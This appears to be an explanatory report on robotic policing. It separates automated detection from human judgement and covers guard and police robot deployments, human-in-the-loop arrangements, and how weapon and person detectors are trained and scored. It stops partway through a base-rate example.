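# Human judgement and automated detection in robotic policing

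## What robotic policing is, and how detecting differs from judging

Robotic policing is the use of ground robots or drones by police or private security to patrol, watch, warn or apply force. The machines carry cameras and other sensors, and many also have software that detects people, vehicles and some objects in the sensor data. Police and security firms also want to know things that no sensor records directly, such as whether a person has permission to be on a site or is about to commit a crime.

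A guard robot is a mobile robot that patrols a site by itself, records what it senses and sends alerts to people. One might be crossing a car park at 2 a.m. when its camera detects what looks like a person pulling at the door of a parked car. Someone then has to work out whether there really is a person there, what the person is holding, whether the car is theirs, whether they mean to steal, and what should be done.

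A guard can check whether software has correctly detected a person by replaying the footage. If the software marks a person and the guard sees a litter bin, the software was wrong, and a second guard would almost certainly agree. What someone is holding can also be checked by looking, though the picture may be too dark or too coarse to tell without a better view. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey of these machines and the law on them by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a case in Chula Vista, California, where police sent a drone after someone reported a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the responding officers that the man was unarmed. The operator could correct the report without knowing what the man intended.

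Whether the car is theirs is a fact the picture doesn't show. Software could read the number plate and look up the registered owner, but the person might have borrowed or hired the car, or be the owner's daughter. A human guard would probably ask to see the key. Facts about place, time, role, permission and history change what an act means, and together they make up its context.

Intent is what a person was trying to bring about, as distinct from what their movement caused. A few seconds of footage could look the same for a thief pulling at a car door handle, a driver who has walked up to the wrong car, and someone checking that they locked their own. More evidence can help. A person who tries every handle along a row of cars is probably not looking for their own. But that is an inference from a pattern of behaviour, and a closer view of the hand would not have been enough to make it.

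Deciding what to do is yet another kind of question. Two guards could agree on every fact, including that the person is a thief, and still disagree about whether to call the police, shout, or switch on the floodlights, because they might weigh protecting a stranger's car window against the risk of a fight differently.

Detection means deciding from sensor data that a person, object or event of a defined kind is present. Judgement means deciding what a detected event means and what response it warrants, given intent and context. Detection covers the person and the object in their hand, while judgement covers who owns the object, what the person intends and how to respond.

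The definition of an event can build a judgement into what looks like detection. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used 928 clips from Amazon Ring home cameras, which residents had posted to Ring's neighbourhood-watch app. Hired annotators sorted the clips into six activities and labelled 62 of them as vehicle break-ins. The description of that activity gave "tries to open a vehicle door" as an example. A camera can record someone pulling a door handle, but calling it a break-in also requires a belief that the car isn't theirs. That belief may well be sound for these clips, because residents mostly use the app to share posts about crime and safety, but it would be unreliable in a car park full of people going home.

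Two annotators first reviewed each clip. In 40% of cases they disagreed on at least one question, and a third annotator broke the tie. The questions also covered the subject's gender and skin tone, so the annotators probably disagreed about the act itself less often.

Jain and colleagues then asked three AI models that could read images, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a crime was happening in each clip and whether the police should be called. They class the first question as factual and the second as normative, with no ground truth (no recorded correct answer to check a reply against). The annotators had found a crime in 39.4% of the clips. Gemini never said a crime was happening, while GPT-4 said so in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time. GPT-4 refused to reply to the police question in most cases,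 and recommended calling them in 20% of the rest. Compared with clips of a person waiting at a front door, clips of a vehicle break-in, like the car-park scene, made Gemini more likely to recommend calling the police and Claude less likely. All three models were more likely to recommend it when the clip was set at night.

Those models date from early 2024, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still lists the inconsistency, but its example is GPT-4's reply from the earlier study, so it adds no newer evidence. The distinction between a factual and a normative question has held up better than the rates, although it is slightly too simple. Whether a crime is happening depends on ownership and intent, which a few frames may not show, so "it depends" was sometimes the careful answer.

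### The machines

There is no agreed definition of a robot. Isaacs and colleagues define it broadly as a mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes that information and acts on the result. This definition covers a remote-controlled drone as well as a machine that patrols alone. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, adds that a police robot performs a task that human officers have traditionally done.

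The robot in the car park is most likely a wheeled patrol robot. The best-known American model is Knightscope's K5, which has thermal cameras and can read number plates. Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of security robot systems in the United States over the past decade, according to KUAR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which the New York and Los Angeles police have both adopted, do similar work where there are stairs or rough ground. Drones watch from the air. Chula Vista launches its drones from the roof of police headquarters, and staff fly them from an operations centre that receives their video.

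A bomb-disposal robot is a tracked or wheeled vehicle, often with an arm, that an officer drives from a safe distance. According to Joh, American police departments already had hundreds of robots in 2016, most of them of this kind. Among the rarer types, The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028* mentions humanoid robots that direct traffic at China's borders and a crowd-control robot with all-round vision in Thailand.

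### Autonomy in moving, watching, deciding and using force

Makers and reporters call many of these machines "autonomous", a word that covers four separate abilities. The first is moving without a driver. The second is watching without anyone at a screen, and raising an alert when the software finds a match. The third is selecting a response to what the robot has found, and the fourth is using force. A robot can have the first two without the others.

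The *Technical Reference Book* (2024), a guide to AI for police from INTERPOL and the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, describes a patrol robot that, in this example, uses AI only to detect and avoid obstacles. One algorithm recognises objects in the robot's path and another picks a way round them. The robot's sensors also gather information about the surroundings for operators in a command centre.

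Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) describes the DPR2, a four-wheeled patrol robot that drives itself and compares faces and number plates with lists of wanted people and vehicles. The robot also alerts an operations room to suspected thefts, street fights and people carrying blades, and officers then act. These claims come from the police's own exhibition stand, so they deserve some caution. They also mix detection with judgement, because a blade is a visible object, while identifying a theft requires deciding whose property it is and what the person meant.

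A machine can be armed or autonomous without being both. In July 2016, police in Dallas fixed a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. An operator controlled the robot remotely, and Joh points out that it could not make independent decisions.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a machine's work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and note that its independence can differ at each step. Military engineers have long built machines that are independent in some ways but not others. The paper describes a Samsung sentry gun that picks out targets by itself with motion detectors but cannot move about or fire by itself. A precision-guided munition does nearly the reverse, as it travels and triggers by itself but towards a target that a person has chosen.

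A robot's autonomy can also differ from one task to the next. An officer might steer a robot by hand through a building, supervise it as it crosses a yard, and leave it to patrol alone overnight. Isaacs and colleagues give this as a reason the autonomy of police robots is hard to define. Calling a robot autonomous means little without specifying the task.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role in robotic policing is usually described as being in, on or out of the "loop" that runs from sensing to acting.

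A system with a human in the loop cannot take a given action until a person approves it. China's AnBot, as Joh described it in 2016, could patrol on its own, but it would grab someone with its mechanical arm or use its electric riot-control tool only when a remote operator gave the command.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a 2018 example from the magazine of ASIS International, a trade body, a security robot approaches an intruder and plays an announcement telling them to leave. An officer in the control room can take over and speak through the robot's loudspeaker.

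With a human out of the loop, the system completes the action before anyone can approve or stop it. DEEP Robotics (2026), the robot's maker, describes a mild case at an industrial park in Singapore. A four-legged patrol robot identified someone smoking in a no-smoking area, turned, approached and gave a spoken warning. The alert and live pictures reached the park's system just as the robot spoke, so nobody had approved the warning first. If a guard watching the feed could have cut off the loudspeaker in time, the human would count as on the loop.

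These labels apply to particular actions, not to whole robots. A single robot could warn smokers with nobody in the loop but need an officer's approval before taking any action against them. Approval does not guarantee much thought. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who approves strikes by reflexively pressing a button exercises little, if any, judgement. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires a person to have the information, time and authority to decide on the use of force rather than just confirm a decision already made.

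Two other terms matter when considering how much depends on human approval. A less-lethal weapon, such as a Taser or pepper spray, is used to stop or deter a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. People often call these weapons non-lethal, though they can kill. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after deployment by learning from new data or feedback.

### What counts as a mistake

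A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert raised when what the robot is looking for is not there. Whether an alert is false therefore depends on what the robot's owners set it to find. Suppose the person at the car door is a driver with a stiff lock. An alert is correct if the robot is meant to report anyone in the car park after midnight, but an alert from the same frames is a false alarm if the robot is meant to report car thieves.

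Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches, so for car theft it is the share of thieves who set off an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Raising one tends to lower the other. A robot that sent an alert whenever anyone touched a car door would miss hardly any thieves, but it would also send the guard a false alarm for every driver going home. Stricter settings would reduce the false alarms but let some thieves through. INTERPOL and UNICRI advise looking at precision where false alarms do serious harm, as when an innocent person comes under suspicion, and at recall where misses do.

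The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. Nearly everyone who pulls at a car door has a right to open it. Software that rarely mistook a driver for a thief would still check so many drivers that its false alerts could outnumber its correct ones. A low base rate can also make a useless system look good. INTERPOL and UNICRI give the example of a police agency in which very few officers misuse funds. A program that labelled every officer honest would almost always be right but would never find a culprit. They therefore warn against relying on overall accuracy, which suppliers often quote.

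All of these measures require someone to establish what was really there in each case. An assistant with the footage can check whether a person was present. To check for theft, somebody would have to follow up each alert, ask about keys and ownership, and also find the thefts that set off no alert. No record shows whether the police should have been called. As a substitute, Jain and colleagues counted each recommendation to call the police on a clip with no annotated crime as a "false positive", a term they put in quotation marks. This substitute is reasonable but imperfect, since a resident might have good reason to call the police about a confused old man on the doorstep at 2 a.m. who has broken no law.

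## What guard and police robots do today

### One patrol, step by step

In *The Autonomous Security Force*, a sales page, Knightscope, which makes the K5, describes its patrols as a chain of seven levels that begins with sensors and ends with the police. Because it is a sales page, it is good evidence of how the company means to divide the work between software and people, but poor evidence of how well the arrangement works. In the car park at 2 a.m., the chain would go roughly as follows.

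People choose the robot's patrol route. Knightscope offers patrol paths for each site, and the robot follows its path at walking pace. It steers around obstacles by itself, and this can go wrong. In 2016 a Knightscope robot rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. Software can also change the route during the night. When another sensor detects something, Knightscope's robots move towards that place with no person involved.

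As a robot passes a row of cars, its cameras film in every direction, in both visible light and thermal infrared. Software detects a person beside one of the cars and reads that car's number plate.

More software then filters which alerts reach a person. According to Knightscope, 90% of the alerts from older security systems are noise, and its own software closes routine alerts before a human sees them. If that share held at a site with 1,000 alerts a month, staff would see about 100 of them. Closing an alert about a person at a car door is already a judgement. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a theft that the software has closed as routine, and the car's owner may be the first to discover it. Knightscope says it logs every decision its software makes, so a customer could at least check a sample of the closed alerts.

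If the software keeps the alert open, the robot may give a voice warning. Knightscope puts these automatic warnings on the third level of its chain, before any human has looked at the alert, so the person at the car could hear a warning that no human decided to give. The warning might make a thief leave, but it would probably annoy a driver who is struggling with a stiff lock.

On the fourth level, a remote analyst checks every event the software passes up. The analyst can talk to the person remotely and help send someone there. A supervisor, whom Knightscope calls "the accountable human in the loop", then assesses the risk and has the authority to escalate. A guard, armed or unarmed, goes to the car, directed by the remote team, and is the first person in the chain who could ask to see a key. The police come last, once the facts meet what the company calls the legal threshold, and an officer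 decides whether to arrest anyone.

A person must decide whether to send a guard, but the system can close an alert or give the first warning without a human decision. Knightscope tells customers that a machine cannot make "the judgment call that matters", but by its own account, software makes most of the decisions about which events are important enough to show a person.

### Why many programmes ended

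Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, searched news articles and asked contract holders what had happened to their robots. In August 2026, it reported with 404 Media that it had found 21 American deployments since 2015, and that at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had both won and lost the most contracts.

The 62% figure is not a reliable failure rate for security robots in general, because reporters are more likely to hear about a police robot in Times Square than about one in a private warehouse, and some of the 13 were trials with a fixed end. Knightscope claims 434 clients, but it also sells fixed cameras and emergency call towers, so its client list doesn't show how many robots there are.

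In one of the better-documented pilots, a Knightscope robot called DubBot patrolled a parking garage in Dublin, Ohio, from 25 July 2025 until the city ended the pilot on 12 May 2026, as Vugrincic reported in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (2026). It identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for a year of two robots, one of which never went into service. It expects nearly half of that back, which would leave a cost of $67,548, or roughly $230 for each day of the pilot. A city spokeswoman said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

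A robot that reports no crime may have scared off every thief, missed every thief, or patrolled a garage with no thieves. Counts of break-ins before and during the pilot would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the city collected no other measures of performance, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*.

San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for one month in 2024. The robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, the airport's spokesperson told Proof News, and it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000. The price was probably not the main obstacle, since an average private guard in the United States earns about $40,000 a year.

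Salem, Oregon, used three robots from a local company, Daxbot, to deter trespassers in a downtown parking garage. The robots recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared the data with police. The three-month pilot ended in April 2026, and the city said it had no more money for robot security.

Daxbot's robots have also disappeared from a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, and neither the campus nor Daxbot explained why the contract ended. One of the robots had become famous for giving an order to leave to an onlooker who stayed anyway. Adam Pioth, who posted the video of the encounter and visited the robots often, told Proof News that they later stopped shouting that he was trespassing and would just pause, face him and roll slowly on. If Daxbot made that change on purpose, it removed the behaviour that depended on knowing who had a right to be there.

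In New York, a Knightscope robot operated overnight at the Times Square subway station during a pilot program that expired in 2024. By the end of the program, it was reportedly sitting unused in an empty shop. The city didn't answer Proof News' questions about why it had not renewed the program.

None of these operators said a robot had misread someone's intentions. San Antonio cited faults in communication and navigation, Salem cited money, Dublin gave a vague reason, and the other two gave none. The closures are better evidence that customers did not find the robots useful enough than that the robots judged people badly.

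Knightscope has since bought Event Risk, a national firm of human guards. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that technology cannot do everything "and neither can people", but that the combination could be powerful. The company has lost money since its founding in 2013 and hopes adding people will increase its share of the security market, so the purchase could reflect a need for revenue as much as a view about what robots can't do. Daxbot has moved into pavement surveys. Since September 2025, at least nine American cities have hired it to check whether their pavements comply with disability law, which doesn't require the robot to judge people's behaviour.

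### The crime figures from Huntington Park

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that a robot's visible cameras can sometimes deter crime. He doubts that robots prevent or solve crimes better than people do, and calls them "security theater". Government Fleet's *Calif. City Deploys Autonomous Security Robot* (2020) reports police figures from Huntington Park, California, that seem to contradict him. The police compared the area where a Knightscope robot patrolled between June and December 2019 with the same area in the same months of 2018, before the robot arrived.

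| Measure | June–December 2018, no robot | June–December 2019, with robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded police activity | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

Government Fleet printed the change in arrests as a 27% reduction, but arrests rose.

Comparing the same months in both years controls for seasonal differences. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall in crime reports. If reports came in independently and at a steady rate, two periods with these totals would typically differ by about nine, and these differ by 22. But crimes come in clusters. One thief working along a row of cars can produce ten reports in a night, so big swings are more common than this calculation suggests. The rise from 11 arrests to 14 could easily be due to chance.

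The larger problem is that nobody knows how many crimes there would have been in 2019 without the robot. Crime may have been falling across the whole city. If the police put the robot there because 2018 had been an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway. Comparing the area with a similar one that had no robot, called a control area, would help separate these possibilities. Suppose crime reports in a comparable park had fallen by 20% over the same two periods. On that trend, the robot's area would have had about 38 reports in 2019 without the robot, so the robot could account for a drop of about 12 reports instead of 22. The police would also need to count crimes in the surrounding streets, in case the thieves had moved there.

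Citations are an even weaker measure, because they depend on officers being there to write them. A fall from 120 to 38 could mean that people behaved better, or that fewer officers patrolled an area that now had a robot.

The robot was also not fully working. In October 2019, in the middle of the favourable period, a woman pressed its emergency button to report a fight, and the robot reportedly told her to step out of the way. The police chief said its alert features were not yet connected to his department. Any effect on crime in those months therefore probably came from people seeing the robot and its cameras rather than from faster help.

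Salem's experience is a good reason to be careful with before-and-after comparisons. A police sergeant there told Proof News that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since the robots left, but he couldn't say whether the cause was new traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols. Crediting Huntington Park's robot with the fall in crime reports that followed its arrival would, by the same reasoning, mean crediting the robots' departure with Salem's fall in complaints.

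### Hangzhou's 230,000 warnings

Fifteen robots have worked at road junctions in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou since 1 May 2026. Each is 1.88 metres tall, rolls on wheels and swings its arms in time with the traffic lights. The robots use cameras and radar to look for riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

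China's traffic police robots use a shorter process than Knightscope's. Their maker, SUPCON Information, says they move between pre-set positions without remote control, though police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. When the software finds a violation, the robot speaks to the offender. TV Yumurí's *Funciona primer escuadrón de robots policías de tráfico de China* describes a robot asking a driver to move back behind the stop line, which he did at once. If an offender ignores three reminders, the system files the data and sends it to a police centre. So no person approves the reminders or the report to the police.

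LaPresse (2026) cites police data for the claim that the robots have deterred drivers and pedestrians from more than 230,000 violations. The Chinese reports make a smaller claim. *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次* (盛 and 李, 2026) gives the traffic police's figure as the number of times the robots performed *quandao* (advising or urging someone), which here means spoken reminders about violations. A reminder to a driver who is already over the line comes after the violation, and the total includes reminders that people ignored. It is unclear whether three reminders to the same rider count once or three times.

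The figure of 230,000 is believable as a count of reminders. The robots work more than nine hours a day, according to 骆 and 李 (2026) in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*. Over four and a half months, each of the 15 robots would have given about one reminder every five minutes, which isn't many for a busy junction.

SUPCON also says the robots helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. This is closer to evidence of deterrence, but Reuters could not verify it, and the Hangzhou police did not reply to its request for comment. The claim also has the same weakness as Huntington Park's figures, because The Standard mentions no comparison with similar junctions that had no robots.

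The company says its software is more than 95% accurate but does not specify what that means. If it meant that 95% of the warnings were correct, about 11,500 of the 230,000 would have been mistakes. A mistaken reminder delays a cyclist by a few seconds and may be embarrassing, but the same error rate would be much more serious for a robot that accused people of theft.

Traffic rules suit automated detection unusually well because a robot applying them has far less to work out than one looking for trespassers or thieves. A wheel over the stop line is normally a violation whatever the driver intended, and software can detect that a rider has no helmet without identifying the bike's owner. Context still matters sometimes, as when a driver crosses the line to let an ambulance through.

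The robots seem to take over some routine work. 骆 and 李 report a 30% to 50% improvement in police workload at main junctions in peak hours, but don't explain how it was measured. Wang Yinghui, a deputy squadron leader, told them that officers could spend the time saved on emergencies and helping the public. A recent upgrade lets the robots turn to watch several approaches to a junction instead of only one. SUPCON has nearly 50 of the robots working in about eight cities and expects to have nearly 200 by the end of 2026.

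### How people see guard robots

A person walking past a robot usually can't tell which of its actions a human has approved. Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States about this and other concerns for *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023). They showed them pictures of a K5 in an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. None of the interviewees had knowingly met a security robot, so their answers describe expectations.

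The interviewees thought a robot might deter crime by being there and bring help faster. They also saw it as less of a threat to women than a human guard could be. They would accept some surveillance in places with a clear risk, but objected more to facial recognition. One of their main worries was not knowing who controlled the robot. Some assumed an operator controlled it, and others wondered how much it decided by itself.

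One man thought he might feel safer with a robot protecting a parking lot. He imagined it telling someone "you're not supposed to be here, and that's not your car", which assumes the robot has a way to tell whose car it is.

The study can show what kinds of hopes and worries people have, but not how common they are, because the sample was small and included no Black participants and nobody over 64. Marcu and colleagues held the interviews in the summer and autumn of 2020, during large protests against police brutality, which may have led participants to talk more about race and policing.

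In one experiment they review, only half of the participants followed a security robot's verbal instructions. If that holds outside the laboratory, some people will leave when a robot warns them, and a guard will have to deal with the rest. In another experiment, people found polite guard robots friendlier, fairer and less intimidating. Studies conflict on whether women trust such robots more than men do.

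### Robots that officers drive

Unlike security firms, tactical teams mostly have an officer drive the robot into a place that may be dangerous and watch what its cameras pick up. Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg News, in a report reprinted by HuffPost Greece, that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use its Spot robot. The operator steers with a tablet that resembles a video-game controller. Spot uses its sensors to navigate and map its surroundings, while the operator decides where it should go and interprets the images.

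In 2022, police in St. Petersburg, Florida, sent a Spot robot towards a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, so they could watch him and find out whether he was armed. Police used the Chula Vista drone in much the same way in the incident with the lighter. In North Andover, Massachusetts, a Spot helped assess a chemical waste accident at a middle school.

Police can also use the robot for more than observation. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police used a Spot to corner him, then used tear gas. John Ragosa, the state trooper who operated the robot, said the man was stunned by it. An unarmed robot can evidently put pressure on someone, although in this case a trained officer decided when and how to do so.

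The strongest argument for these robots is that they take risks in place of officers. During a standoff in 2024, gunfire hit a Massachusetts State Police robot called Roscoe several times, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts*. The robots are expensive. Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts force paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including accessories. In 2021 the New York police returned theirs after a public outcry over cost and surveillance, but later restarted the programme and bought two. Athens' municipal police have also acquired a four-legged robot. In the caption to a video introducing it, the city wrote that the robot doesn't eat or get tired and needs only a charged battery.

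US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is among the newest buyers of Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot dog. On 27 August 2026 it published a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots without competitive bidding (Popa, *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*, 2026). On 25 September it signed a $1,304,296 order with RADeCO, a Connecticut distributor, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). The order is for ICE's firearms and tactical office. RADeCO's version of Spot, called Cerberus, can carry sensors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

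ICE's order covers four Spot robots, according to Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. ICE's planning document describes robots that staff operate remotely to inspect places and assess hazards. ICE says that the robot does not replace officers or human judgement, in a statement quoted in NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). An official also said that the robots would not make arrests. These statements fit how other police forces use Spot, but they leave the range of uses fairly open. ICE's documents mention smuggling tunnels and a five-foot arm that can see on top of closets and bunk beds, which suggests that the robots would search places where people live, as well as tunnels and chemical spills.

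International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* reports that nearly 300 Boston Dynamics employees signed a petition against the company's sale to ICE. They objected to working with the agency, which they accused of brutalising civilians. ICE said that the main user would be its investigations unit, which handles transnational crime, and Boston Dynamics denied that the robots would support detentions or deportations. The company stood by the sale, citing terms that forbid customers to arm its robots or use them to harm or intimidate people.

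Those terms also require American police buyers to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start using it. NHPR reported that Boston Dynamics did not answer questions about what it does when a customer breaks the rules. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg News that the public can't rely on a company's goodwill to limit what police do with its machines. ICE has not said where it will use the robots or what training its agents will get before they drive them.

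## How a robot detects people and objects

### From sensor to alert

A guard robot's sensors record the scene, a neural network marks what it recognises in each picture, and tracking software links those marks over time. A rule then picks out the events the site's owner wants to hear about, and the robot sends an alert.

An ordinary camera records the most detail, including colours and number plates, but it needs light. In the dark it must keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify a weak signal, which fills the picture with specks. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm things give off, so a person stands out at night against cold tarmac, though what they are holding may not. Lidar is a laser sensor that measures distance by timing how long each pulse of light takes to bounce back. An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from something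 about 15 metres away. Lidar records distances and shapes in any light, but not colours or writing.

*ARGUS* (Timofte, Dimian and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype patrol robot that combines visible-light and infrared cameras with lidar, a microphone and motion sensors. The lidar helps it find people who are standing still, whom a motion sensor would miss. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

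The camera sends its pictures to a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers. For each picture, the network outputs a set of boxes, each with a label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the car park, it might output a person at 0.93, a car at 0.97 and a knife at 0.31, with the knife box drawn around the key in the driver's hand. The scores can be treated as probabilities only if someone has checked them against real results and corrected them. Nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 would then be right.

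ARGUS takes about 240 milliseconds to look for weapons in a picture, so it can check roughly four pictures a second. A person who is in view for five seconds would produce about 20 boxes. Tracking software works out which boxes belong to the same person, mostly by comparing each new box with where the last one was heading. The robot can then send one alert instead of 20 and measure how long someone has been standing beside a car. Tracking often fails when people pass behind things. If someone walks behind a van and the software treats them as a new person when they come out, it starts timing them from zero again.

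The robot then checks the detection against a rule. A rule such as "person in this zone after 22:00" combines a label, a minimum confidence score, a position and a time. Because the robot moves, it has to locate itself on a map before it can determine whether the person is inside the zone. The site's staff usually write such a rule, which applies regardless of who the person is.

An alert is usually a picture with a label, a place and a time. ARGUS stores low-priority events for later and sends urgent ones to security staff by email and text message.

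### How a detector learns what a person looks like

Engineers train the network on pictures in which human annotators have drawn the correct boxes. The network's first predictions are poor. For each picture, a formula called a loss function turns the differences between the network's boxes and the annotators' boxes into a single number, the loss. An algorithm works out how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the loss, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineers repeat this many times over the full collection of pictures.

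*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector whose precision rose from about 38% to 94% during training, and whose recall rose from about 36% to 89%. Both improved fastest in the first 20 to 30 passes through the training pictures. Those pictures included scenes without weapons, which taught the network what to leave unmarked. The researchers then tested it on new pictures, because a network can do well on its training pictures by memorising them.

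Training a network to detect people works well because annotators largely agree on what a person is. Two annotators given the same picture of a car park would draw nearly the same boxes around nearly the same people, so almost all the training examples are consistent. Mannequins, posters and reflections in shop windows are harder to label, but written instructions can settle most of these cases. The annotators of the Ring clips, by contrast, often disagreed. If half the annotators called a scene a theft and half didn't, the network would have no consistent answer to learn.

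Agreement isn't enough if the training pictures leave out relevant objects. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that public collections of weapon pictures mostly show guns and knives, in scenes from outside India. A detector trained only on guns and knives has no label for an iron rod. The researchers wanted to detect blunt weapons, which they thought were more relevant to Indian streets, so they filmed 15 scenes with a smartphone and labelled iron, wooden and plastic rods in 336 frames. But 15 scenes are too few to show how rods look in every street and every kind of light, and an iron rod on a building site is probably not a weapon.

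### How testers score a detector

Testers first need to decide when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, and the network draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the score is 0.67. Testers commonly accept a box that scores at least 0.5.

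If the test pictures contain 100 people, and the network draws 95 boxes of which 90 are right, its precision (the share of its boxes that are right) is 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Its recall (the share of the people it finds) is 90%.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. With a threshold of 0.3, the key in the driver's hand would trigger a knife alert. A threshold of 0.6 would remove that false alarm, but would also miss a real knife that scored 0.5 because it was in shadow. As the researchers lowered the threshold in the 2026 weapon test, precision stayed close to 100% until recall reached about 90%, then dropped. Finding most of the remaining weapons would mean accepting many more false alarms.

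The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed weapon is than a false alarm, so a site's owner cannot determine it by testing. The same detector could sensibly have a low threshold where a guard checks every picture before acting, and a much higher one where an alert sends armed police.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall as one number from 0 to 1. A stricter version also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes that are roughly in place but fit loosely lower the score.

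### How accurate detectors are, and what makes them worse

People are easier to detect than handguns, largely because they are bigger. Suppose a robot's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. Ten metres away, the picture covers a width of 20 metres, or 96 pixels per metre. A person 1.7 metres tall would be about 163 pixels high, while a 20-centimetre handgun would be only 19 pixels long. The gun would have to be within about six metres to span 32 pixels, while a person would still span that many at about 50 metres.

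The standard scoring method counts an object as small if it covers less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) reports that its baseline, an ordinary object detector, had a strict average precision of 0.209 for small guns, 0.497 for medium ones and 0.375 for large ones. Across all sizes, the detector scored 0.428 under strict scoring but 0.837 when an overlap of 0.5 was enough. So it often found the gun but drew the box inaccurately, which hardly matters if the aim is to alert a guard. Strict scoring also penalizes small objects more, because a seven-pixel error greatly reduces the overlap for a 20-pixel box but barely changes it for a 100-pixel one. The 0.209 therefore probably exaggerates how much worse the detector is at noticing small guns, though detection clearly gets worse with distance.

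*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists other difficulties, including poor video, changing light, objects that look like guns and a shortage of labelled footage. In its method, one model decides whether a video clip contains a gun, and an object detector then looks for the gun's position only in clips that the first model flags.

Partial cover also hinders the detection of weapons more than the detection of people. Someone standing behind a car is still recognisable from the chest up, but a hand holding a pistol hides much of its grip, and a pistol pointing at the camera shows little of its usual outline.

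The best recent test results come from the 2026 surveillance detector, which had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 unseen pictures. All but 444 of those pictures, or about 80%, had a weapon in them, a far higher share than in pictures from a real car park.

Timofte and colleagues tested ARGUS at a mock entrance to a secured site, under natural and artificial light. In detecting weapons, which included knives, batons and blunt objects, it had a false-positive rate of 4.1% and a false-negative rate of 5.8%. They also report a figure of 89.3%, which they call precision in one place and accuracy in another. It could be precision if about 27% of the people tested carried a weapon. It can't be accuracy, because those error rates imply an accuracy between 94.2% and 95.9%, whatever share of people were armed. The researchers don't report how many people they tested. They say recognition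 got slightly worse in low light and when an object was partly hidden, but they don't give separate figures for those conditions.

The test for people was face recognition, which had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and a false-negative rate of 4.1%. Matching a face to a list of authorised staff is harder than detecting that somebody is there, so these figures don't show how often a patrol robot would miss a person.

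### Why most weapon alerts would be wrong

Suppose a robot passes 2,000 people a night and 1 in 10,000 of them is holding a drawn weapon. Its detector has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of the people who have no weapon. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are lower than those Timofte and colleagues reported for ARGUS.

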